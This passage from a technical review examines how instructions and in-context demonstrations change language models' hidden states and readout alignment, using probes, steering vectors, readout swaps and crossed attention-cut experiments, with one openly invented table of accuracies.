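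The method used 16 labelled prompts per class on ten datasets and six models, from GPT2-XL to a 34-billion-parameter Llama 2. It improved the F1 score by about 20% over the strongest competing method, which used the same number of labelled prompts, and by up to about 100% over the model's ordinary answers. In a test on OPT-2.7B, one labelled prompt per class was enough to beat the other methods.

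Computing centroids from the probabilities of the whole vocabulary worked less well. The paper attributes this to lost information, but a readout with far more tokens than dimensions generally preserves nearly everything in the state. A more likely cause is that distances between probability vectors depend mostly on a few common tokens. Hidden Calibration is a small supervised classifier. It shows that the states supported better answers, but the extra labels supply a direction that the model did not use.

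A shared shift of the states is a weaker repair, but it can still achieve a lot. Choraria and colleagues subtracted each sentence's state without examples from its state with examples, averaged the differences over sentences, and added a multiple of this average $\bar c$ to the states without examples. The score of token $v$ becomes

$$E_v \cdot (h_i + \lambda \bar c) = E_v \cdot h_i + \lambda\, E_v \cdot \bar c$$

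The shift adds the same amount to a given token's score for every sentence. It can raise the labels above other words and move the threshold between them, but it can't rotate the boundary. On film reviews it still reached about 86% accuracy, compared with about 95% for real demonstrations. At the layer used, the states without demonstrations must therefore have separated about 86% of the reviews correctly along the label-difference direction, given the right threshold.

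This is a best case, since the researchers tried many layers and strengths, but it suggests that on an easy task with two labels, much of what demonstrations add is the choice of label words and a suitable threshold. The shift recovered less of the full performance on the two tasks with more labels. Choraria and colleagues also counted how many tokens were effectively competing at each layer, and found that the competition narrowed to the label set in the later layers only when the prompt included demonstrations.

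### Do demonstrations also improve the representation?

Kirsanov and colleagues found that capacity rose at the final token and concluded that demonstrations improve both the representation and readout alignment. Yang and colleagues found almost no gain in separability. The two results are compatible, mainly because capacity can keep rising after probe accuracy has levelled off, as the classes become more compact.

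The work on Hidden Calibration gives more direct evidence that the classes do become more compact. For each pair of classes, the researchers projected the final states onto one direction and measured how much the two distributions overlapped. Half the overlap is the lowest error rate possible with that direction, so an overlap of 0.4 means at least 20% errors. On OPT-2.7B, adding demonstrations clearly reduced the overlap along the direction between the class centroids. The spread within each class also shrank, generally more than the distance between classes did. This improves the representation, though a flexible probe might have separated the classes nearly as well before they became more compact.

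Yang and colleagues found a related change. As they added examples, the states varied appreciably in fewer directions. If demonstrations stretch the states along a label-difference direction that already separates the classes, both capacity and alignment rise while probe accuracy stays the same. The two studies may partly describe the same change with different measures, but the changes can't be the same in general, because capacity was nearly constant across the five-example runs whose accuracy varied so much.

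Studies disagree about whether adding examples to the prompt improves alignment with the readout. On OPT-2.7B, the overlap along the label-token direction stayed high however many examples the prompt contained, whereas Yang and colleagues found steady improvements in much larger models. Differences in model size, datasets or measures could explain this. GPT2-XL gained little from demonstrations even when the researchers used its hidden states instead of its answers. The effect of examples on alignment therefore probably depends on the model.

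### Reading one state with another readout

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, separated the state from the readout by swapping readouts between stages of training. They took a final state $h$ from one saved version of a model and scored it with the readout from another. If the state changes from $h$ to $h'$ and a token's readout vector from $w_v$ to $w'_v$, the change in the token's score has three parts:

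$$h' \cdot w'_v - h \cdot w_v = (h' - h)\cdot w_v + h \cdot (w'_v - w_v) + (h' - h)\cdot (w'_v - w_v)$$

A prompt can produce only the first part, because it leaves $w'_v$ equal to $w_v$. The swap isolates the second part by keeping $h$ the same.

One of their tasks was to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell singular from plural almost perfectly after 512 training steps, but the model's own readout was still at chance, as was the best readout from any other intermediate stage. These accuracies compare only the two verb forms, so the failure was not due to other words outscoring both.

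In Pythia-1B at step 1,000, replacing the readout with the fully trained one raised accuracy from 0.800 to 0.925. But when He and colleagues rotated the final readout as a whole to match the early one as closely as possible before swapping it in, accuracy was only 0.566. The gain therefore depended on how the whole set of readout vectors was oriented, and the swap alone does not establish that the states were good and the early readout was simply immature.

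Their results for general next-word prediction held under this control. The readout from step 1,000 lowered prediction loss by 1.50 nats for states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats for states from step 512. After the rotation, intermediate readouts still did better than the states' own readouts. The researchers also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout closed the gap between probe and answer sooner, and the models' final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other.

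This lag is largest early in training. Later, each state works best with its own readout or one from a neighbouring stage. An undertrained readout is therefore unlikely to explain failures like those in Llama 3.1 8B. The same readout gave good answers there with some sets of examples and bad answers with others, so the prompt must have changed the states.

### Small differences that decide the answer

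A change in the final state can be too small to matter for the overall geometry and still decide between two labels. To test this, Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, used singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions in the state space and measure how strongly the readout amplifies each one. Xu then sorted the directions into 20 equal bands, from most to least amplified.

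For each text, Xu replaced the state's component in one band with its average over other texts and measured two effects. If the token scores change by $\delta\ell$, and $p$ holds the original probabilities, these are

$$D = \sum_v (\delta \ell_v)^2, \qquad F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta\ell)$$

The logit distance $D$ weights every token equally. $F$ approximates the change in the predicted probabilities and depends mostly on likely tokens. If "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half, raising one logit by $\varepsilon$ and lowering the other by $\varepsilon$ gives $D = 2\varepsilon^2$ and $F = \varepsilon^2/2$. The same change to two very unlikely tokens gives the same $D$ but an $F$ of almost zero.

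In ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, changes in the weakest band moved the scores less than random changes of the same length, but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. This happens because the two most likely next words tend to differ along these directions, although the vocabulary as a whole varies little there. However, the total effect on the prediction exceeded that of random changes in only 47 to 68% of texts, depending on the model, and a small share of texts accounted for most of the extra loss.

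In a classification prompt, the likely next words are often the labels. The difference between "Joy" and "Anger" could therefore lie partly in directions that the readout amplifies least. If so, two sets of examples could produce states with nearly the same capacity but different answers, as in the five-example runs. This is a conjecture, since Xu used web text and code and tested only the final state, but it is a good reason to judge alignment by how the answer changes as well as by distances or shares of variance.

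*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, by Xu, seems to be an earlier version of this work. It tested whether distances between states at each layer matched the readout's directions better than random ones, and found that small models lost this match in their late layers during training while larger models kept it. The November 2026 paper is instead about the weakest directions.

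### Direction matters more than length in the late layers

Experiments that change the states directly also show the readout's effect on geometry. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters calendar questions, such as which month comes four months after May. They added vectors to the states in two places. At the word for the starting month, the vector pointed from that month's average state to another month's. At the final token, it pointed from the average state for one predicted answer to the average for another.

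Changing the starting month shifted the answer in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, while changing the final token had its main effect in the last third. This fits the late rise in alignment that Yang and colleagues found, though the calendar prompts contained no demonstrations. Some of the late effect is expected because the researchers grouped the final states by the model's own answers, so the vectors pointed towards particular output words.

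They next changed either the direction of a state or its length. Turning the final token's state towards another answer still worked in the late layers, whereas changing its length had no effect at any layer. A simplified form of the readout explains why. If the state is its length times a unit vector, $h = \lVert h\rVert\,\hat h$, the score of each token is

$$E_v \cdot h = \lVert h\rVert\,(E_v \cdot \hat h)$$

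Making the state longer multiplies all the scores by the same number, which can make the model more confident but can't change which token scores highest. In these models, a normalisation step just before the readout also removes differences in length.

On ordinary text, the angle between two tokens' states in early layers was unrelated to how similar their predictions were, but in late layers the two were related. Plain distance had no stable relationship with predictions at any depth, because it also reflects length. Measures in the capacity study, such as the largest distance within a class, can therefore change when some states become longer, even if this doesn't affect the readout.

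Rotating the states of the input words had no effect at any layer, although adding vectors to the same words had worked in early layers. Haim and McNamee caution that structure decodable from early layers may not be usable for controlling the answer. They tested interventions on only one kind of question. They also scored only the 12 months instead of the whole vocabulary, so their results show which month the model favours over the others, but not whether it would answer with a month at all.

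## Experiments that can tell the routes apart

A prompt placed before the text can affect the answer through the content tokens, the tokens after them, or both. Probes and capacity curves describe the states at both sets of tokens, but they don't show which changes the answer depends on. To separate the routes, an experiment has to block each one alone and then both together, because when only one is blocked, the same information may arrive by the other.

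### Crossing two cuts

The emotion prompt that Kirsanov and colleagues used has an instruction, then a sentence, then the word "Category" and a colon. Information about the instruction can reach the colon in two ways. In the direct route, the colon attends to the instruction, or to "Category" after "Category" has attended to the instruction. In the route through content, the sentence's tokens attend to the instruction and the later tokens attend to the sentence.

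One cut blocks the route through content by preventing the sentence's tokens from attending to the instruction. The other blocks the direct route by preventing "Category" and its colon from attending to the instruction. Both cuts apply to every head in every layer. The word "Text" and its colon, which come just before the sentence, count as part of the instruction because they could otherwise carry information from it to later tokens.

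The accuracies below are invented. They compare only the five emotion words, so guessing gives 20%.

| | Sentence can attend to the instruction | Sentence cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Later tokens can attend to the instruction | 90% | 85% |
| Later tokens cannot | 40% | 20% |

Let $F(d,c)$ be the accuracy, where $d$ is 1 if the direct route is open and $c$ is 1 if the route through content is open. The effect of each route alone is

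$$F(1,0)-F(0,0) = 85-20 = 65, \qquad F(0,1)-F(0,0) = 40-20 = 20$$

and the interaction is

$$F(1,1)-F(1,0)-F(0,1)+F(0,0) = 90-85-40+20 = -15$$

Together the routes add 70 points, which is 15 fewer than the sum of their separate effects. This negative interaction means that the routes overlap on some sentences, which the model would get right by either route alone.

The two routes' effects can overlap by chance, without one route being a backup for the other. Some shortfall from the sum of the separate effects is unavoidable, because adding both to the starting 20% would give an impossible 105%. With neither route open, the model misses 80 sentences in every 100. The direct route corrects 65 of them and the route through content corrects 20. If these successes were independent, the two routes together would correct about 69, for an accuracy of 89%. The invented 90% is close to that, so chance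 overlap is enough to explain the shortfall.

A positive interaction would mean that the routes depend on each other. This could happen if the prompt marked certain words in the sentence and also made the colon's query match that mark.

Closing the content route in the intact model lowers the score by 5 points, although that route adds 20 on its own, so an experimenter who made only this cut would see a smaller effect. Averaging the two figures gives 12.5 points for content, and the same calculation gives 57.5 for the direct route. Wang and colleagues used this kind of average to divide the effect of context between queries and keys on one side and values on the other.

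Estimating the interaction also takes more data than estimating a single accuracy, because it combines four accuracies. With 500 sentences per condition and independent errors, the 95% margin of error on the −15-point interaction would be about ±7 points.

If the four conditions give a clear result, repeating the cuts in a few neighbouring layers at a time can show the depth at which each route operates. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* used windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Starting with cuts in all layers is safer, because information can pass through the layers above or below a window.

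### The route through content is broader than reorganisation

The cuts define the routes by position. A sentence's tokens could carry a copy of the request, "classify the emotion", which the model then reads at the colon. In the 40% condition, this would count as an effect through content, although the sentence's emotional features might be no easier to separate than before.

One check is to measure how the prompt changes the content states, average that change over many sentences, and subtract the average before later tokens read the states. A copied request should be much the same for every sentence, so the subtraction removes most of it. A change that separates joyful from angry sentences must differ between them, so at least part of it would remain. If subtracting the average lowered accuracy in the 40% condition to 20%, the content tokens were probably passing on the request.

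The direct route is easier to interpret. In the 85% condition, the content states contain no information about the instruction, so the whole gain comes from how the later tokens use the unchanged content. This is repackaging, possibly combined with a better fit to the readout.

### Swapping the content states

A second experiment produces the same conditions without blocking any attention:

1. Run each sentence after the instruction, and again after neutral text of the same length. Save the keys and values of the sentence's tokens at every layer.
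2. In the run with the instruction, replace them with those from the neutral run. Only the direct route now carries the instruction.
3. In the neutral run, insert those from the run with the instruction. Only the route through content now carries it.

The swap has to cover every layer, because after a swap at one layer, the sentence's tokens could attend to the instruction again at the next. The two runs need to be the same length because keys also depend on position.

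If the donor run had no text before the sentence, the second step would be almost the same as the first cut, because tokens that cannot attend to the instruction compute nearly what they would without it. Putting neutral text there makes the swap a more independent check, because the later tokens always have a normal passage to attend to. If the cut and the swap disagree, one of them has probably disturbed the model in some other way.

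*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) used a closely related swap to study how models report the source of an answer. Models with 7 to 32 billion parameters read a one-sentence document and answered a factual question. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" whether the document states that fact or describes snow on the hills. When asked where the answer came from, it reports "context" in the first case and "knowledge" in the second.

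The researchers exchanged the saved keys and values of the question and answer between such runs before asking about the source. The question and answer were worded identically in both runs, and the documents were the same length. Every report followed the transplanted states, in all four models and in both directions. Restoring a run's own states, or using a donor from the same condition, changed no reports. Removing or replacing the document after the answer also changed no reports, although the models could quote the replacement. The document therefore affected the later report through the states of the question and answer, and direct access to it made no difference.

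These rates apply only to runs that gave the expected answer and report to begin with. In all but one case, that was between 92% and 100% of runs. The experiment tested reports about sources, so it doesn't show that an instruction works the same way. Its result is ambiguous in the same way as that of the 40% condition, because the transplanted states could record which evidence was available, which source the model used, or both.

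Patching states at a single layer can help locate a prompt's effect in depth, but identifying the route requires separate patches at the content tokens and at the final token. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, found that models did 6 to 26 points worse when the question came before the image. Patching states from image-first runs into question-first runs had almost no effect in early layers but sharply restored accuracy in a narrow band of middle layers. An early patch can fail because the important difference has not yet arisen or because later layers rebuild it.

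They also retrained a few layers at a time on each test question. On one model and benchmark, training layers 16 to 20 recovered 26.2 points, and training layers 5 to 9 recovered almost as much, 25.2. A model can evidently learn to compensate in almost any of its layers, so retraining is a poor way to locate the original problem.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table gives the predictions for a prompt that works through only one route. The last column describes a prompt that leaves the classes as separable as before and only aligns them with the label words.

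| Measurement | Reorganisation | Repackaging | Readout alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probe on content tokens | Improves | No change | No change |
| Class probe on final token | Improves | Usually improves | Little change |
| Model's own answers | Improve | Improve | Improve |
| Only the direct route open, by cut or swap | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Depends on the route |
| Only the route through content open, by cut or swap | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Depends on the route |

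Readout alignment is a property of the final state, so a prompt could improve it by either route. Comparing a final-token probe with the model's own answers can identify readout alignment, but the interventions can't. Swapping readouts between training stages is another test, though it changes the readout itself, which no prompt can do.

A probe at the final token may also fail to improve under repackaging, if the model already collects the feature there by default.

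### When either path is enough

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* shows how misleading a single cut can be. In its main task, an image has four panels, each with a shape and a letter, and the question asks for the letter inside one shape. The model works out which panel to read at the word that names the shape, and the colon before the answer needs this information. The researchers blocked attention to the shape word in three ways:

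| Tokens that could not attend to the shape word | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| The colon only | 99.7% |
| The tokens between the shape word and the colon only | 90.6% |
| Both | 25.3% |

The connection seems hardly to matter when only one cut is made, but making both reduces the model to about the level of guessing among four panels. Blocking the same tokens from attending to the token before the shape word preserved 99.9% of answers, so general damage doesn't explain the drop.

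The image comes first in these prompts, so neither path runs through the content, and both would count as direct in the crossed test. The direct cut therefore has to cover the template tokens as well as the final one. If only the final token were blocked, the request could still arrive through "Category", and the experimenter might wrongly credit the sentence's tokens with the remaining accuracy.

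The same model had two ways to read the letter itself. It kept 98.5% of its answers when no head at the colon could attend to the image, and 96.4% when the tokens between the shape word and the colon could not. When those tokens and just 32 heads at the colon were blocked together, it kept only 2.6%. The researchers had found no backup heads in their search at the colon because the backup was at other tokens.

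Paths don't always overlap like this. *What's in the Image?* (2024) made similar cuts to a model's attention to an image. When the generated tokens could not attend to the image, the model still had an F1 score of 0.4, because the tokens of the written query passed on some of the image information. When the query tokens could not attend to the image, the model failed completely, so the generated tokens' direct access to the image was not enough on its own.

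A path can also remain active without determining the answer. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied a small encoder that chooses among options, each with a name and a description. When they moved every name to another option's description, the model followed the name on 67% of 320 questions after ordinary fine-tuning. Blocking attention to the names in four middle layers cut this to 16% and left accuracy with the original names at 90%.

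Two versions trained with randomised names followed the name only 11% and 16% of the time, but the rate rose to between 56% and 58% when the researchers blocked attention to the descriptions. The model still read the names after this training, but the descriptions outweighed them. In the crossed test, an effect of this kind would appear only when the stronger route was closed.

### Length, position and unfamiliar states

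Any text before the content changes the content's states, even if it sets no task. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, a general system message alone lowered the average cosine similarity between the image tokens' states and their states for the image alone from 1 to 0.91. Adding the question lowered it to 0.86. A researcher who compared the question with no text at all would attribute the whole change to the question, although the system message accounts for most of it.

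Distance also matters. With the question first, the accuracy gap grew from 5 to 8 points as the image went from 64 to 324 tokens. Adding 5, 40 or 120 padding tokens after the question made almost no difference. Repeating the question after the image closed the gap, while a short cue there closed only part of it. When comparing prompts, matching token counts and keeping the content at the same position prevents most of these problems.

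Blocking attention can also create states that never occur in normal use. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the prompt, blocking the prompt makes every remaining weight five times as large. The resulting loss may come from this change as well as from the missing information. A gentler version keeps the prompt's positions visible but replaces their keys and values with ones from neutral text. Blocking the same number of random heads shows roughly how much damage any such cut would do.

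Large edits have the same problem. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, studied robot models that predict both video and movements and often ignore the instruction. They isolated the part of an object's representation that depended on whether the instruction named it, then added 32 times that amount to the requested object's representation. This raised the success rate on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%. Training the model to strengthen the same signal worked better. They suggest that the direct edit pushed states outside the range the later layers usually receive, and that training let those layers adapt.

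### Probes that find the wrong thing

A probe can find a feature at a point where the answer doesn't depend on it. In the encoder that Khan and colleagues studied, probes could read an option's name from its marker token's state at layer 0, but the knockout had its effect in the middle layers. The researchers also erased the direction that one probe used, and the answers did not change. This is little evidence about whether the feature was used, because the edit was weaker than a random one. Edits along a probe's direction need to be compared with random edits of the same size. Afendulev and colleagues made this comparison in two of their models and found that steering the states along fitted directions reversed at least 98.9% of the source reports, while random directions of equal length reversed at most 1.1%.

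The opposite error is to treat a weak probe result as evidence that a feature is absent. Ji and colleagues trained probes to tell the requested object from the others in a robot model that often ignored instructions. The probes averaged 51.5%, where chance was 50%. Yet their amplification experiment, on a version of the model trained for another benchmark, shows that a faint signal of this kind can control behaviour once it is amplified enough.

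Ji and colleagues' data also show how a probe can score well without using the instruction. Each image had 80 patches, of which about 7 showed the requested object, 7 showed other objects and 66 showed background, so a probe that always answered "not the target" would be right on 91.1% of patches. They therefore left out the background and averaged the accuracy on target and non-target objects, which lowered this strategy's score to 50%.

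The emotion data have a milder form of the same problem. With five equally common emotions, a probe for joy that always predicts "not joy" is right 80% of the time. Using balanced accuracy, or a single probe that classifies all five emotions, avoids this.

### Controls that narrow the explanation

Comparison prompts can show which part of a task prompt causes an effect. Random words with the same number of tokens as the task prompt show the effect of having any preceding text. An unrelated instruction, such as a question about the capital of France, adds the effect of being asked something. The difference between its effect and the real instruction's effect is specific to the task.

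That part may be small. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* compared two questions about one image, "What sport is on TV?" and "What is the cat doing?". Both questions changed the image states in almost the same way relative to the image alone, with 92% to 96% of the change shared. One image may not be typical, but the result shows how much comparing against a no-prompt baseline can exaggerate a task-specific effect.

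For demonstrations, the corresponding controls are unrelated examples of equal length and the original examples with shuffled labels. The unrelated examples show how much of the gain comes from format and length. Shuffling the labels at random, separately for each example, tests whether it matters which label goes with which text.

Controls should also disturb the model about as much as the interventions they are compared with. In one test, Wang and colleagues replaced all the examples, which changes many more tokens than replacing only the new input, so a larger effect might just reflect extra noise. Their capitalisation tasks count against this explanation, because the smaller replacement did more harm in those tasks.

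Probes need their own control. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which a probe has to learn an arbitrary but fixed label for each word from the model's states. A probe that does well on these tasks can memorise, so its success on a real property is weaker evidence that the model's states encode that property. For prompts, it is useful to compare how much an instruction improves the probe on emotions and on arbitrary labels. If both improve equally, the instruction has made words easier to identify without favouring emotion.

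A control must also be able to fail. Pola and Balasubramanian patched content words that came before the instruction, so the causal mask guaranteed that the patch would change nothing. The same patch would have been informative if the instruction had come first.

Choosing the best layer or set of heads on the test data exaggerates its effect. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* ranked heads on 200 pairs of runs, used another 100 to choose how many heads to include, and reported results on 500 more. Writing down predictions in advance also helps. Khan and colleagues did so, and 9 of the 12 predictions they could score were wrong, including the one about where in the network the model read the names.

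### Which parts researchers have tried

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* comes closest to testing both routes with a question as the prompt. On 250 yes/no items, where guessing gives about 50%, its researchers blocked the answer position from attending to the question or to the image:

| Blocked connection | Question before the image | Question after the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 58.8% |
| Answer to question | 58.0% | 53.2% |
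| Answer to image | 48.0% | 58.8% |

When the question came before the image, the answer depended on the image tokens and not on direct access to the question. The researchers did not block the image tokens from attending to the question, so the answer may have used the question's effect on those tokens. The researchers' interpretation is that the answer may have come from the image with little regard to what the question asked.

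Their repeated-question prompts give some indirect evidence. Putting the question both before and after the image keeps the direct route that a question at the end provides, and also lets the question change the image states. On Winoground, a difficult test of matching images to captions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 31.8% with one copy of the question and 37.5% with two. On NaturalBench, another benchmark, its score barely changed (35.1% with one copy and 35.0% with two), while Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 27.7% to 19.1%. Changing the image states may therefore help or harm, though the extra copy could also affect the scores by giving the answer position another question to attend to.

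Other studies have each done part of such an experiment. In its robot experiments, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* blocked the instruction's path to the image tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues added flags to list items, and *Lost in the Prompt Order* moved the states of answer options between prompts. Wang and colleagues masked attention between examples, but their four-way design did not cross the two routes.

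No published study appears to have made both cuts, separately and together, for an instruction or a set of demonstrations placed before a text. No study seems to have swapped the content states of the same sentences in both directions between prompted and neutral runs, either. Kirsanov and colleagues' 500 test sentences would suit both experiments, since capacity measurements already exist for them under all three kinds of prompt.
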